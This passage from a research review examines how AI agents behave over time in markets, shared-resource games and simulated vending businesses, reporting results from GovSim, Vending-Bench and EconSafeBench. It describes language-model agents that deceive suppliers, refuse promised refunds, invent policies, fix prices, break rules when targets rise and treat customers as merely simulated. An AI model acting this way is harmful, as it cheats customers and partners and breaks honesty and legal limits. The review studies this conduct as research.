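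Kazinnik said in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025) that the Q-learners' tendency to exit early was stronger than the team had expected. She suggested adjusting how such agents learn so that they reflect the full range of outcomes. Haupt and Narayanan's corrections have the same aim.

### Speculators that hold back

*AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises* (Yang, 2024) studies two Q-learners that decide whether to attack a currency whose exchange rate a government is defending. A learner that doesn't attack earns 0. Attacking costs 18 and, if it succeeds, earns an amount equal to the market pressure on the currency, which averages 50. In most cases an attack succeeds only if both learners attack. Each learner sees a noisy signal of the pressure and again updates only on the immediate payoff. The table gives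 the signal above which the learners attack.

| | Accurate signals | Poor signals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory | 35.9 | 18.3 |
| Learning rate 0.01 | 35.6 | 26.8 |
| Learning rate 0.05 | 37.3 | 37.2 |
| Learning rate 0.1 | 41.8 | 63.2 |

With accurate signals, slow learners behave almost as the theory predicts. With poor signals, they pass up attacks that would have been profitable on average, and fast learners hold back more than half the time. Yang's explanation, which resembles the hot stove effect, is that a learner that attacks alone loses money, lowers its estimate of what attacking at that signal earns, and may never discover that the attack would have been profitable.

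In both games the learners avoid the action with the uncertain payoff. This protects the currency, because the uncertain action is attacking it, but produces a run on the fund, where the uncertain action is staying invested. Yang predicts that learners with unlimited, costless training would attack more, which seems to conflict with the fund result, where investors grew more cautious as training went on. The two are compatible if the extra training in Yang's case means more experiments and slower updates rather than more rounds at the same learning rate.

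Learning errors can even produce high profits. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji trace some collusion between trading algorithms to a self-confirming bias in learning.

### Does this apply to systems that firms use?

These experiments use basic Q-learning, which stores its estimates in a table. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) finds little evidence that this method is important or widespread in real pricing. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) raises the same objection and notes that most results concern specific algorithms in specific market models.

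Learning by trial and error can also be very slow. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), the learning time in a well-known Q-learning experiment on pricing corresponds to dozens of years in a real market. The paper replaces Q-learning with a modern method that maximises average reward per period and so needs no discount factor. In some runs, this method learns far faster. Yang (2025), in a discussion of the paper by Dou, Goldstein and Ji, doubts that real traders train their algorithms offline for so long, or that market conditions stay the same during training.

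*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) defends Q-learning as the main building block of the systems that learned to play video games and Go. It concedes that Q-learning learns too slowly to be trained in a live market, but argues that firms can first train an algorithm against copies of itself.

The objection is a good reason to doubt that the exact figures, such as a run at θ = 0.85, would apply to a real fund. It is a weaker reason to doubt the hot stove effect, which needs only an agent that learns from its own choices and tries an option less after a bad result. More advanced agents may not escape the effect entirely. In *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a deep-learning agent with memory, trained to be neutral towards risk, was still slightly risk-averse when choosing between a certain and a risky option. Real markets may also make the bias worse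 by limiting experiments. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) notes that simulated pricing algorithms usually explore as much as they need, but that exploring this much would cause a real firm substantial losses.

The choice of algorithm probably matters less than whether the agent can see how the options it turned down would have done. The Q-learning investors updated only the estimate for the action they had taken, so after redeeming they learned nothing from the fund's later success. A real investor can look up how the fund did and correct the mistake for free. A shop that has stopped offering a low price can't check in the same way, because nobody can observe which customers would have come back.

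## Do groups of AI agents exhaust shared resources?

Rivals who share a fishery can overfish it even when each is patient, and learning by trial and error can make agents more short-sighted. Since at least 2017, researchers have tested what happens when groups of AI agents share a renewable resource. Many of these groups have run down resources that could have lasted. Others have sustained them, mostly when the resource was plentiful or when the agents could talk, agree on rules or exclude one another.

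### The same learner alone and in a group

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained learning agents to collect apples in a simple video game. New apples grow only near existing ones. The chance that an apple grows in an empty spot is 10% per step when more than four apples are nearby, but only 1% when there are one or two. If the agents pick a patch bare, it stays bare until the game restarts after 1,000 steps. Each agent learned by deep Q-learning with γ = 0.99 and was rewarded only for the apples it collected.

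An agent on its own learned to harvest sustainably. Agents in groups left plenty of apples while they still moved at random, but as they got better at finding apples, they began to take them all. At the worst point in training, the apples were gone about halfway through each game, and the agents collected less than half as many as when they moved at random.

The default discount factor was 0.99 throughout, so impatience alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The externality is a more plausible explanation, since when an agent leaves an apple unpicked so that more can grow, the benefit goes mostly to other agents. The comparison is imperfect because the lone agent played on a smaller map. But apples on that map were not especially hard to exhaust, as a single agent moving at random sometimes picked them all.

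The groups later recovered because agents began removing one another from the game. Each agent could fire a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps. The agents ignored the beam at first, then learned to use it when apples were scarce, and eventually used it even when apples were plentiful. Harvests rose slightly above their original level because fewer agents were picking at any one time. With the beam switched off, groups often exhausted the apples before the game ended.

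In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents had the beam. It drove the others out of a territory, in effect becoming its sole owner, and harvested there sustainably while they stripped the rest of the map. When all the agents had the beam and walls made some patches easy to guard, the first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time.

### Language models at the lake

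*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a widely copied test for language models. Five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. Each month they choose their catches in private, then see what everyone took and discuss it. If fewer than 5 tonnes are left, the fish die out. Otherwise, the remaining fish double, up to 100 tonnes. A run lasts 12 months. Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to a pasture and a polluted river.

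Five agents can each catch 10 tonnes a month indefinitely, but a slightly larger catch, which would not look reckless in any single month, depletes the stock. If they catch 51 tonnes a month in total instead of 50, the stock at the start of the following months is 98, 94, 86, 70 and then 38 tonnes, which is too little for another catch of 51.

If all five agents keep to the limit, each catches 120 tonnes over the year. If they split the whole lake in the first month, each catches 20. If four keep to the limit and the fifth takes everything they leave, the fifth still catches only 60. Emptying the lake early therefore gives up a larger long-run catch, both for the group and for any agent whose neighbours would have held back. An agent that expects the others to empty the lake has no such reason to wait.

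Most models emptied the lake. The survival rate is the share of runs, across the three versions of the game, in which the resource lasted all 12 months.

| Model | Survival rate | Average gain per agent, out of 120 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 59 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40% | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 32 |
| Eight others, including GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B | 0% | 20 to 24 |

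A replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, also found that larger models do better. Newer models have improved on these rates but have not solved the problem. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a similar fishery where each agent now needed 7 tonnes a month to stay in the game. The lake could supply 50 tonnes a month and the five agents needed only 35, but only 72.5% of runs lasted the full 12 months, and only 52.5% of runs did so without any agent starving.

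Piatti and colleagues attribute most failures to the agents' inability to work out the long-term effects of a catch. Part of the evidence is that groups lasted about four months longer on average when given a prompt based on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) quotes the prompt, which told each agent that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. That amount was the sustainable limit, so the prompt may have helped more by doing this calculation for the agents than by raising a moral question.

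Communication helped too, cutting over-use by about 21%. Most of what the agents wrote to one another was negotiation, but their agreements were fragile. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the survival rate fell from 53% to 33% and the average gain almost halved. In some runs, though, the four persuaded the newcomer to catch less.

Groups can also fail by catching too little. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which agents had to eat a fixed amount each round and were not told how their catch affected their later income. A run ended when the stock collapsed or the first agent starved. Where fish grew back quickly, some groups of smaller models that began with altruistic norms caught too few fish and starved, while groups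 that began with selfish norms often lasted longer. A short run in this simulation therefore does not always indicate overfishing.

### A reserve that lasts until it becomes scarce

GovSim measures whether a resource survives, but it has no benchmark for what patient and selfish agents would have done in the same position. The energy-reserve experiment of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues adds one. Four copies of a model run households that produce and use electricity. Each household has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare during the day, which it can store in its own battery or give to the shared reserve. At night it needs 10 kWh but can cut that by up to 3. It draws on its own battery first and can request the rest from the reserve. If the requests exceed what the reserve holds, every household gets the same fraction of its request and buys the remainder from the grid at a high price.

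The households can't communicate. They see the reserve's current level and expected inflow, but no history, and they don't know that the run will end after 24 rounds. They are told that heavy use lowers the reserve's future capacity for everyone, but they aren't asked to protect it.

Without any savings, the four households need 11 kWh a night from the reserve. The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and, like the fish stock in the Gordon–Schaefer model, renews fastest when half full. In the main test, the researchers changed only the speed of renewal, so that 11 kWh was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times the most the reserve could replace in a round. In two other conditions, they tried faster renewal with higher demand, and more reasoning effort. They ran each of three models ten times in each of the six conditions, for a total of 180 runs.

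To compare the runs, the researchers calculated a reserve gap. The gap for a round is how far the reserve closed below the level at which it renews fastest, as a fraction of that level. If that level is 30 kWh, a reserve that closes at 15 kWh has a gap of 0.5, and one that closes at or above 30 kWh has a gap of zero. A run's reserve gap is the average over its 24 rounds, so a gap of 0.5 can mean that the reserve closed at 15 kWh in every round, or that it closed at or above 30 kWh in 12 rounds and was empty at the end of the other 12.

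| Users of the reserve | Demand 0.8 times peak renewal | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 with more reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Calculated self-interested users, γ = 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 | |
| Calculated self-interested users, γ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

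All three models preserved the reserve while its renewal covered what they needed, but overdrew it as soon as their needs exceeded renewal. Preventing this would have taken little restraint. When the households needed 1.2 times peak renewal, they were short by about 1.8 kWh a round, or less than half a kWh each, and each could switch off 3 kWh. Instead, their requests over the first 12 rounds averaged 1.04 to 1.48 times peak renewal, depending on the model. In 29 of 30 runs at the lower reasoning effort, the reserve ran practically empty. The same households suffered the consequences later, making over 93% of their grid purchases in the second half of the run.

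The calculated self-interested users switch from emptying the reserve to preserving it over a narrow range of γ. At 1.2 times peak renewal, the calculated gap is 0.33 at γ = 0.92, 0.04 at 0.93 and zero at 0.94. Users with an effective horizon of 10 rounds empty the reserve, while those with a horizon of about 17 rounds preserve it.

The researchers decline to conclude that the language models have a discount factor of about 0.9, and one condition supports that decision. When the reserve renewed faster and demand was higher, the models' gaps were between 0.63 and 0.72, while calculated users with γ = 0.90 had a gap of 0.19. The models would need a lower discount factor in that condition than in the main test, so no single value describes them. The calculation is also approximate because it assumes that each user contributes, saves and requests the same fractions in every round.

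More reasoning helped only one of the three models, cutting Gemini-3.1-flash-lite's gap from 0.46 to 0.10 while hardly changing the other two models' gaps. Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and GPT-5.4-mini are small, cheap versions of their makers' models.

Scarcity had a similar effect in Rehm's fishery. When the lake's capacity declined until it could only just feed five agents on average, the share of runs that lasted 12 months without starvation fell from 52.5% to 5%. In a harsher version, the lake could not support all five for long, and the agents could write rules and vote on them. Extended reasoning raised the share of runs without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%. In all eleven successful runs with extended reasoning, the agents expelled members, much as the agents in the apple game saved the apples by removing one another. Without extended reasoning, the agents often proposed expulsions but nearly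 always voted them down.

### How people do in the same game

In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025) put groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents into a later version of the apple game. A tree that loses its last apple disappears for good. Every group faced a programmed bot that over-harvested throughout, and in each of nine scenarios the researchers also removed apples at random on one to three occasions. Only some groups could talk among themselves.

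People left more apples and trees than the GPT-4 agents did, whether or not players could talk, although talking helped the agents more. The GPT-4 groups tended to exhaust everything by the end of a game. People and agents picked apples at similar rates, so the researchers suggest that the difference arose because people tended to spare the last apple on a tree. Only people played a version that was four times as long and had slower regrowth, and the number of trees in it settled at about 60% of the original.

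The result is better evidence about GPT-4 than about language models in general, as GPT-4 was an old model by 2025. People also watched the game on a screen, while the GPT-4 agents worked from a written summary of a map made of text characters. A player that misreads the map may pick a last apple without knowing that it is the last, and would then look short-sighted however much it valued future rewards.

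### When one agent has more power

The agents in GovSim and the energy experiment all had the same rights. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) varies those rights in a game of up to 12 rounds, played by four copies of a model. The pool starts at $120. Each agent's payoff is a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everybody leaves. Whatever is left doubles, up to $120, but if less than $12 remains, the pool is gone. In one version, all four agents choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. In another, a "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In a third, a "king" chooses last and can take everything that remains.

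| Model | Runs that lasted 12 rounds: equal power | With a boss | With a king |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% |

With equal power, the models did much better than in GovSim, at least partly because of the payoffs. An agent that takes $3 gains $1 but loses $0.75 from its own share of the remainder, so even a completely myopic agent gains little by taking more.

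The king's behaviour is one of the clearest cases in this literature of an agent sacrificing its own future earnings. Suppose the other three agents leave $75. If the king takes it all, it earns 25 and the game ends. If it takes only $15, it earns 20 and the pool refills to $120, so it can earn 240 over 12 rounds if the others keep doing the same. GPT-4o-mini's kings took 96% of what was left, and the pool collapsed in the first round of every run. The other agents in those runs had never exceeded a sustainable share, so the king had no need to take the money before they did.

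Borah tested whether the models were only playing a greedy king by replacing the titles with neutral labels such as "Agent D". This made almost no difference to how either GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini behaved. In runs that lasted, GPT-4o's kings took little until the final round and then took a large share, as a patient agent would if it knew when the run would end.

Human kings in the original laboratory experiment took $18.16 on average. In the first round, kings played by GPT-4o took $17.40 and those played by GPT-4o-mini took $72.60. But the human game had only one round, so people had no future income to protect, and a language model that takes the same amount with more rounds to come is less restrained than it looks.

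Greater capability did not reliably help either. GPT-5 failed as king in every run, while the older GPT-4o succeeded in every run. Most of the models in the commons experiments described here are small, mid-sized or no longer current, so their survival rates are a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026. GovSim gives some reason to expect improvement with scale, but the results with kings make that less certain.

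### When the group grows to hundreds

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked each language model to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program, because having a model decide every move for hundreds of agents is expensive. The programs played against one another in groups of up to 256. In each of the resource game's 20 rounds, every agent takes either half or all of its equal share of the stock. If everyone takes a full share in the first round, nothing is left.

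The researchers asked for some strategies that put the group first and others that put the user first. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, groups made up entirely of group-first strategies did well at every size. With Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, any mixture of strategies did well in groups of four, but in groups of 64 even the group-first strategies achieved only half of the possible welfare.

A second test simulated which strategies would spread among 512 users who could see how much others earned and tended to copy the model and attitude of those who earned more. After 2,000 rounds of copying, groups of four in the resource game achieved 91% of the possible welfare, and 56% of users had chosen the group-minded attitude. In groups of 64, those figures were 15% and 19%.

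An agent in a group of four that switches to a full share takes an extra eighth of the stock and bears a good part of the resulting loss itself. In a group of 64, it takes less than an extra hundredth, and nearly all of the loss falls on others. Restraint can also spread when groups are small, because some groups consist entirely of group-minded agents by chance and do so well that other users copy them. A group of 64 hardly ever consists entirely of such agents by chance.

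Gupta and colleagues also found that copying successful neighbours can hasten depletion. A high earner in a shared fishery has often just over-fished, so agents that copy it can end up over-fishing too. In their study, groups lasted about 18 rounds on average when agents could only learn from high earners and 27 when they could only vote on a shared norm.

These results concern what happens once users can ask for selfish strategies and compare earnings. They don't measure how selfish the models are by default, because Willis and colleagues specified which attitude to take in every prompt.

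### Why patient answers need not mean patient conduct

A model may exhaust a shared resource even if it always chooses the larger, later reward on a questionnaire like the one in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*.

In Borah's work, six models answered 50 questions that offered a choice between taking the maximum at once and following a sustainable plan that yielded more over several rounds. Each model chose the sustainable plan at least 92% of the time. GPT-4o-mini also scored 100% on a separate test of how much an agent can sustainably take, but as king it emptied the pool in the first round.

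One reason for the mismatch is that a questionnaire states the later reward. In a shared fishery, an agent has to work out that catching an extra tonne now means catching two tonnes less next month, and nothing in the monthly choice of a catch prompts it to do so. Even an agent that works this out may not know what to do, because the later reward on a questionnaire is certain, while the fish it leaves may go to somebody else.

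Questionnaires also tend to ask about large, visible differences. A questionnaire would easily detect that an agent with γ = 0.90 per day prefers 100 today to 110 tomorrow. A group that catches 51 tonnes a month instead of 50 faces a much less obvious choice, but its lake is failing within six months.

The answers can depend heavily on wording. In one of Rehm's experiments, models voted on a law that would remove them from a failing fishery. The share voting for their own removal ranged from 2.5% to 91%, depending on one sentence of framing. In another experiment, 8% of votes supported an expulsion when the ballot named the agent who would have to leave immediately, and 55% did when the same rule would take effect only in a later crisis. These votes measure willingness to sacrifice rather than patience, but a discount factor estimated from one set of questions could be just as sensitive to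 their wording.

Across the six models in Borah's experiments, the larger the share of the pool that the boss or king took, the less time the pool tended to last, with a correlation of −0.93. Scores on the reasoning tests were only weakly related to how long the pool lasted.

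## Do AI agents running a business cheat customers and partners for quick gains?

Since 2025, researchers have put language-model agents in charge of small businesses, most of them simulated, and many of the agents have refused refunds, lied to suppliers or fixed prices. This conduct hurts the agent in the long run only if the people it cheats can later take their business elsewhere or retaliate.

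### A year with a vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests how well language models run a simulated vending machine. Backlund and Petersson founded Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI systems manage businesses. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It searches the web for suppliers, orders by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Early runs often ended in confusion rather than misconduct. In one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they arrived, declared the business closed, and then tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

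The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, simulates one year and scores the agent by its final bank balance. It adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a multi-player mode called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location and can email, pay and trade with one another.

*AutoVend* (2026) notes that tests score AI sellers mainly on their accumulated economic outcome. A customer's loss therefore lowers the score only if it also hurts the seller financially, for example by reducing sales.

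### When thinking about a refund costs money

Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School worked with Andon Labs to study misconduct in this kind of business (Harvard Gazette, *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, 2026). They tested 20 commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek v3.2. Some agents ran a machine alone, and others competed in markets of four. The researchers told the agents to maximise profit for a year and neither encouraged nor forbade cutting corners.

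Agents refused refunds by calling defects normal product variation or by citing company policies that didn't exist. Three competitors formed a cartel they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member discovered another selling below the agreed price.

Soltes and Jung also charged the agents for the text they generated, so thinking cost money. The agents had previously weighed each refund request, but now they dismissed most of them, often without reading them properly. Soltes compares this to the short-sighted behaviour of people under similar constraints.

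This behavior may not be myopic. If refusing a refund has no later consequences, an agent that skips the review saves both the refund and the cost of thinking about it, and a perfectly patient agent would do the same. Charging agents for thinking is also realistic. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) showed the accounts of a real San Francisco shop run by Claude models. From March to June 2026, the shop took in $17,194 in revenue and spent $15,744 on running the models.

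### Better models, uneven conduct

Andon Labs has published its own observations of successive models. It told the models to do whatever it took to maximise their balance, which is a stronger push than just asking for a profit. The balances in the table come from the single-player test, but some of the conduct was observed in the Arena.

| Model | Average final balance, playing alone | Conduct that Andon Labs observed |
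| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | Avoided refunds, lied to suppliers, organised a cartel |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | Paid no refunds, invented quotes from other suppliers |
| GPT-5.5 | Below Opus 4.7 | Refunded every customer, cited real prices, joined some cartels |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Well below Opus 4.7 | No deception found, some price-fixing |
| Claude Fable 5 | Below Opus 4.7 | Lied to a supplier, started cartels |
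| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | Proposed a minimum price, then undercut it |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Broke truces, paid hardly any refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Invented price histories, misled suppliers about agreed terms |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Hid duplicate shipments as a written policy |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Kept goods it had not paid for |

Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. According to the website Claude World, the model got a 40% discount this way, although it had also bought from the supplier's competitors and placed only one more order with the supplier. In the Arena, it recruited its rivals into a cartel that sold water at $3 and, according to Futurism, steered them towards expensive suppliers.

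The next models behaved better in some ways and worse in others. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found no deception by that model and less price-fixing than before. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described a partial return to the earlier behavior. Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations, against 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. With so few runs, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two models were equally prone to collude. In September, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that none of those three models colluded but all deceived suppliers.

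Opus 5 earned its average balance of $11,182 in a test without rivals, so that figure is not evidence that breaking truces is profitable. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* wrongly attributes the balance to a competition between models, while the Japanese site TechFeed reports the two results separately. In the July round of that competition, the Arena, GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5's 11 broken truces and its total of $8.54 in refunds across six runs also come from the Arena.

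### Do cheated customers leave?

For the first version of the test, Backlund and Petersson published the rule that decides how much the machine sells. A language model sets three numbers for each product: its base sales, a reference price and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. The simulator then calculates roughly

daily sales = base sales × price effect × season and weekday × weather × variety + noise

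and caps the result at the number of items in the machine. Nothing in the rule depends on how the agent has treated customers before. An agent that cheated every customer on Monday would expect the same sales on Tuesday as one that cheated nobody. The suppliers' replies came from a language model that worked from facts about the real company and from what the agent had asked for, so that description has no place for a reputation either.

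Under this rule, an agent that refuses a $3.50 refund ends the year $3.50 richer, whatever its discount factor γ, because the refusal causes no later loss in this simulator. By contrast, a pricing program that doesn't record its overcharges may fail to account for a loss that will actually occur.

Version 2 added the refund requests and could in principle penalize sellers who refuse them, but the results suggest that any penalty is mild. Andon Labs reported that Opus 4.7 received hundreds of refund requests for faulty items and paid none of them, yet by mid-2026 it had the highest single-player balance of any model. Opus 4.6 listed "refund avoidance" among its successful strategies at the end of its year and put the savings at hundreds of dollars. Andon Labs also says that customers in the Arena almost always choose the cheapest option, which leaves little room for loyalty. This evidence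 is indirect, because a very good seller could still do well despite a modest penalty.

Whether refusing a refund is short-sighted also depends on what the agent believes. An agent that expected bad reviews to cost it more than $3.50 and still refused the refund would be acting short-sightedly, even if the reviews never came. In the reasoning that Petersson showed, Opus 4.6 mentioned the risk of bad reviews. It went back and forth several times, then decided to skip the refund and concentrate on finding cheaper suppliers so that the business could grow. This was dishonest, because it had already promised the customer the money, but it gave a long-term reason for its decision.

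Some models identify the customers as simulated. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". 新智元's Chinese news item *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that its successor, Fable 5.2, remembered reading about the test and recalled that each product had a price elasticity, a reference price and base sales. An agent that remembers this formula has good reason to believe that upsetting a customer won't lose it money.

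Fable 5.2 finished twelfth despite treating a supplier's bankruptcy as a possible trap and complaints as possible tests. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts.

### Rivals who remember

Competitors in the Arena can retaliate, so breaking a promise to them may hurt an agent later. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of one broken promise. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14.

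Suppose everyone buys from the cheapest machine, and the three agents split the customers equally if none undercuts the others. At $2.15, each agent earns about 22 cents per customer who comes by, a third of the 65-cent margin. An agent that undercuts the others earns 64 cents, or 42 cents more. If the others respond the next day with a price war that eliminates all profit, the undercutting agent forgoes 22 cents per customer from then on, which cancels its gain in two days. With months left to trade, undercutting looks like a clear sacrifice of long-run profit.

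Sol may not have sacrificed the long run for a quick gain when it broke the agreement, because the Arena rewards rank. TechRepublic describes the agents' mission as making more money than the other models. A price war that hurts every agent equally doesn't reduce the lead of the one that started it. Sol finished first, though only about $400 ahead of Opus 5. The other agents might also have broken the agreement if Sol had waited.

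Breaking a price cartel harms only its other members and benefits the people who buy drinks, while refusing a refund harms a customer. A count of "misconduct" that adds the two together is therefore a poor measure of customers' welfare.

Agents in the Arena can report one another for unfair behaviour, and in some runs Opus 4.8 stayed out of cartels because it decided that colluding was risky and probably against the rules. Andon Labs contrasts this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which refused on ethical grounds. A seller that stays honest to avoid a later penalty is giving weight to the future, but it may start cheating if the threat of a penalty is removed.

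### The last weeks of the year

The simulation ends after one year, and the agents can plan for this. Opus 4.8 kept notes with names such as "endgame_plan". In the original test, the final score counted unsold stock at its wholesale price. Vending-Bench 2 counts only the bank balance, so a bottle that costs $1.50 adds nothing to the score if it is still in the machine at the end. An agent that stops ordering and lets the machine run empty in the last week is therefore maximising its score, although doing this would be bad for a real business.

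The end date would also affect refunds if customers could remember. Suppose a customer buys two drinks a week, each at a profit of 65 cents, and leaves for good if the agent refuses a $3.50 refund. Six more purchases bring in $3.90, so paying the refund is worthwhile if at least three weeks remain. A patient, selfish agent would pay refunds for most of the year and then stop. Opus 4.7 paid none of the hundreds of refunds customers requested, so the approaching end can't explain most of its refusals.

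A much shorter test shows how much a deadline can distort the measure of success. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models invent businesses and run them with real money. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 per business. All 15 lost money. Astra won with an average loss of $89 per business. It had spent little on advertising and sold nothing.

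An agent that had left the money in the bank would have beaten all three. Few businesses recover their starting costs in 77 hours, so a ranking over that period favours whoever invests least. An owner who planned to stay open for years might prefer one of the businesses with a larger loss and a few paying customers.

### Honest sellers that won

The models that cheated most in these tests often didn't earn the most, which suggests that cheating didn't pay well. In Andon Labs' first Arena runs with GPT-5.5, the model earned more than Opus 4.7 while refunding every customer and citing only genuine prices to suppliers, though it did join some price cartels. In five later runs against Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 never accepted an invitation to collude, while Fable 5 started every cartel and came last.

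The comparison suggests that an agent can treat customers decently and still win, but it doesn't prove that honesty raises profits, because the models also differ in skill. Refunds are a small item in the accounts. Saving $400 on them would equal 5% of Opus 4.6's final balance, whereas Opus 4.7 earned over $2,900 more than Opus 4.6 even though both avoided refunds.

Opus 4.8 behaved better than Opus 4.7 and earned much less, but most of its losses had nothing to do with honesty. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run. It often left the machine mostly empty, and in the Arena it kept its Coke price high even after sales had stopped. Petersson links the decline to Anthropic's decision to remove some training meant to develop business skills. The model also did much better when it reasoned less.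 Andon Labs suspects that long reasoning filled its working memory, so it had to condense more of what it knew and lost information as a result.

Opus 4.8 may have paid suppliers more because it was honest. Opus 4.7 used invented quotes to talk suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. A fairer comparison would run the same model for one simulated year with permission to bluff and one without, then repeat both years with suppliers who check its claims.

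### What a rising target does

*When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) takes more care to isolate a cause. Its benchmark, EconSafeBench, contains 828 decisions in which an agent manages a portfolio, quotes market prices, advises clients, sets wages or runs an online platform. An agent breaks a rule if, for example, it hides a fee from customers or pays less than the minimum wage. Across eight models, 8.5% to 40.6% of actions broke a rule. Violations were most common when agents ran the platform or set wages, where the agent's goal conflicts directly with a price ceiling or a wage floor.

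Most models broke more rules when a user asked them to than when they had only a business goal. The limit on how much of a portfolio can go into one asset was an exception. All eight models refused every time a user asked them to exceed it, but two exceeded it in more than 90% of cases when they had only a target return. An explicit request may help by drawing the model's attention to the rule.

Ling and colleagues also ran agents for 30 periods with a memory of earlier periods. The performance target stayed fixed in one version and rose every ten periods in the other. When the target was fixed, all the agents followed the rules throughout the portfolio and wage-setting tasks. The table shows how often they broke the rules in those two tasks when the target rose.

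| Model | Portfolio limit, periods 11–20 | Portfolio limit, periods 21–30 | Minimum wage, periods 21–30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| GLM-5 | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 20% | 45% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 93% | 47% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 100% | 97% | 67% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 90% | 77% | 70% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 60% | 100% |

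No agent broke either rule in the first ten periods, and none paid less than the minimum wage before period 21. The final wage target was 2,200 yuan, below the legal minimum of 2,320, so an agent could meet it only by breaking the law. The portfolio target also rose beyond what a permitted trade could achieve. Only the target differed between the two versions, which is strong evidence that the target caused the violations. On the online platform, a rising target made no difference to seven of the eight models.

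Impatience doesn't explain these results well. The agents had the same number of periods in both versions, and more time would not have let them meet an impossible target legally. The violations don't reflect a general willingness to cheat either, since GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 exceeded the portfolio limit almost every time but always respected the minimum wage. The portfolio result is relevant to the long run because such limits protect clients from large losses later, but the benchmark counts breaches and doesn't track what happens to the clients' money.

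### Real shops that gave too much away

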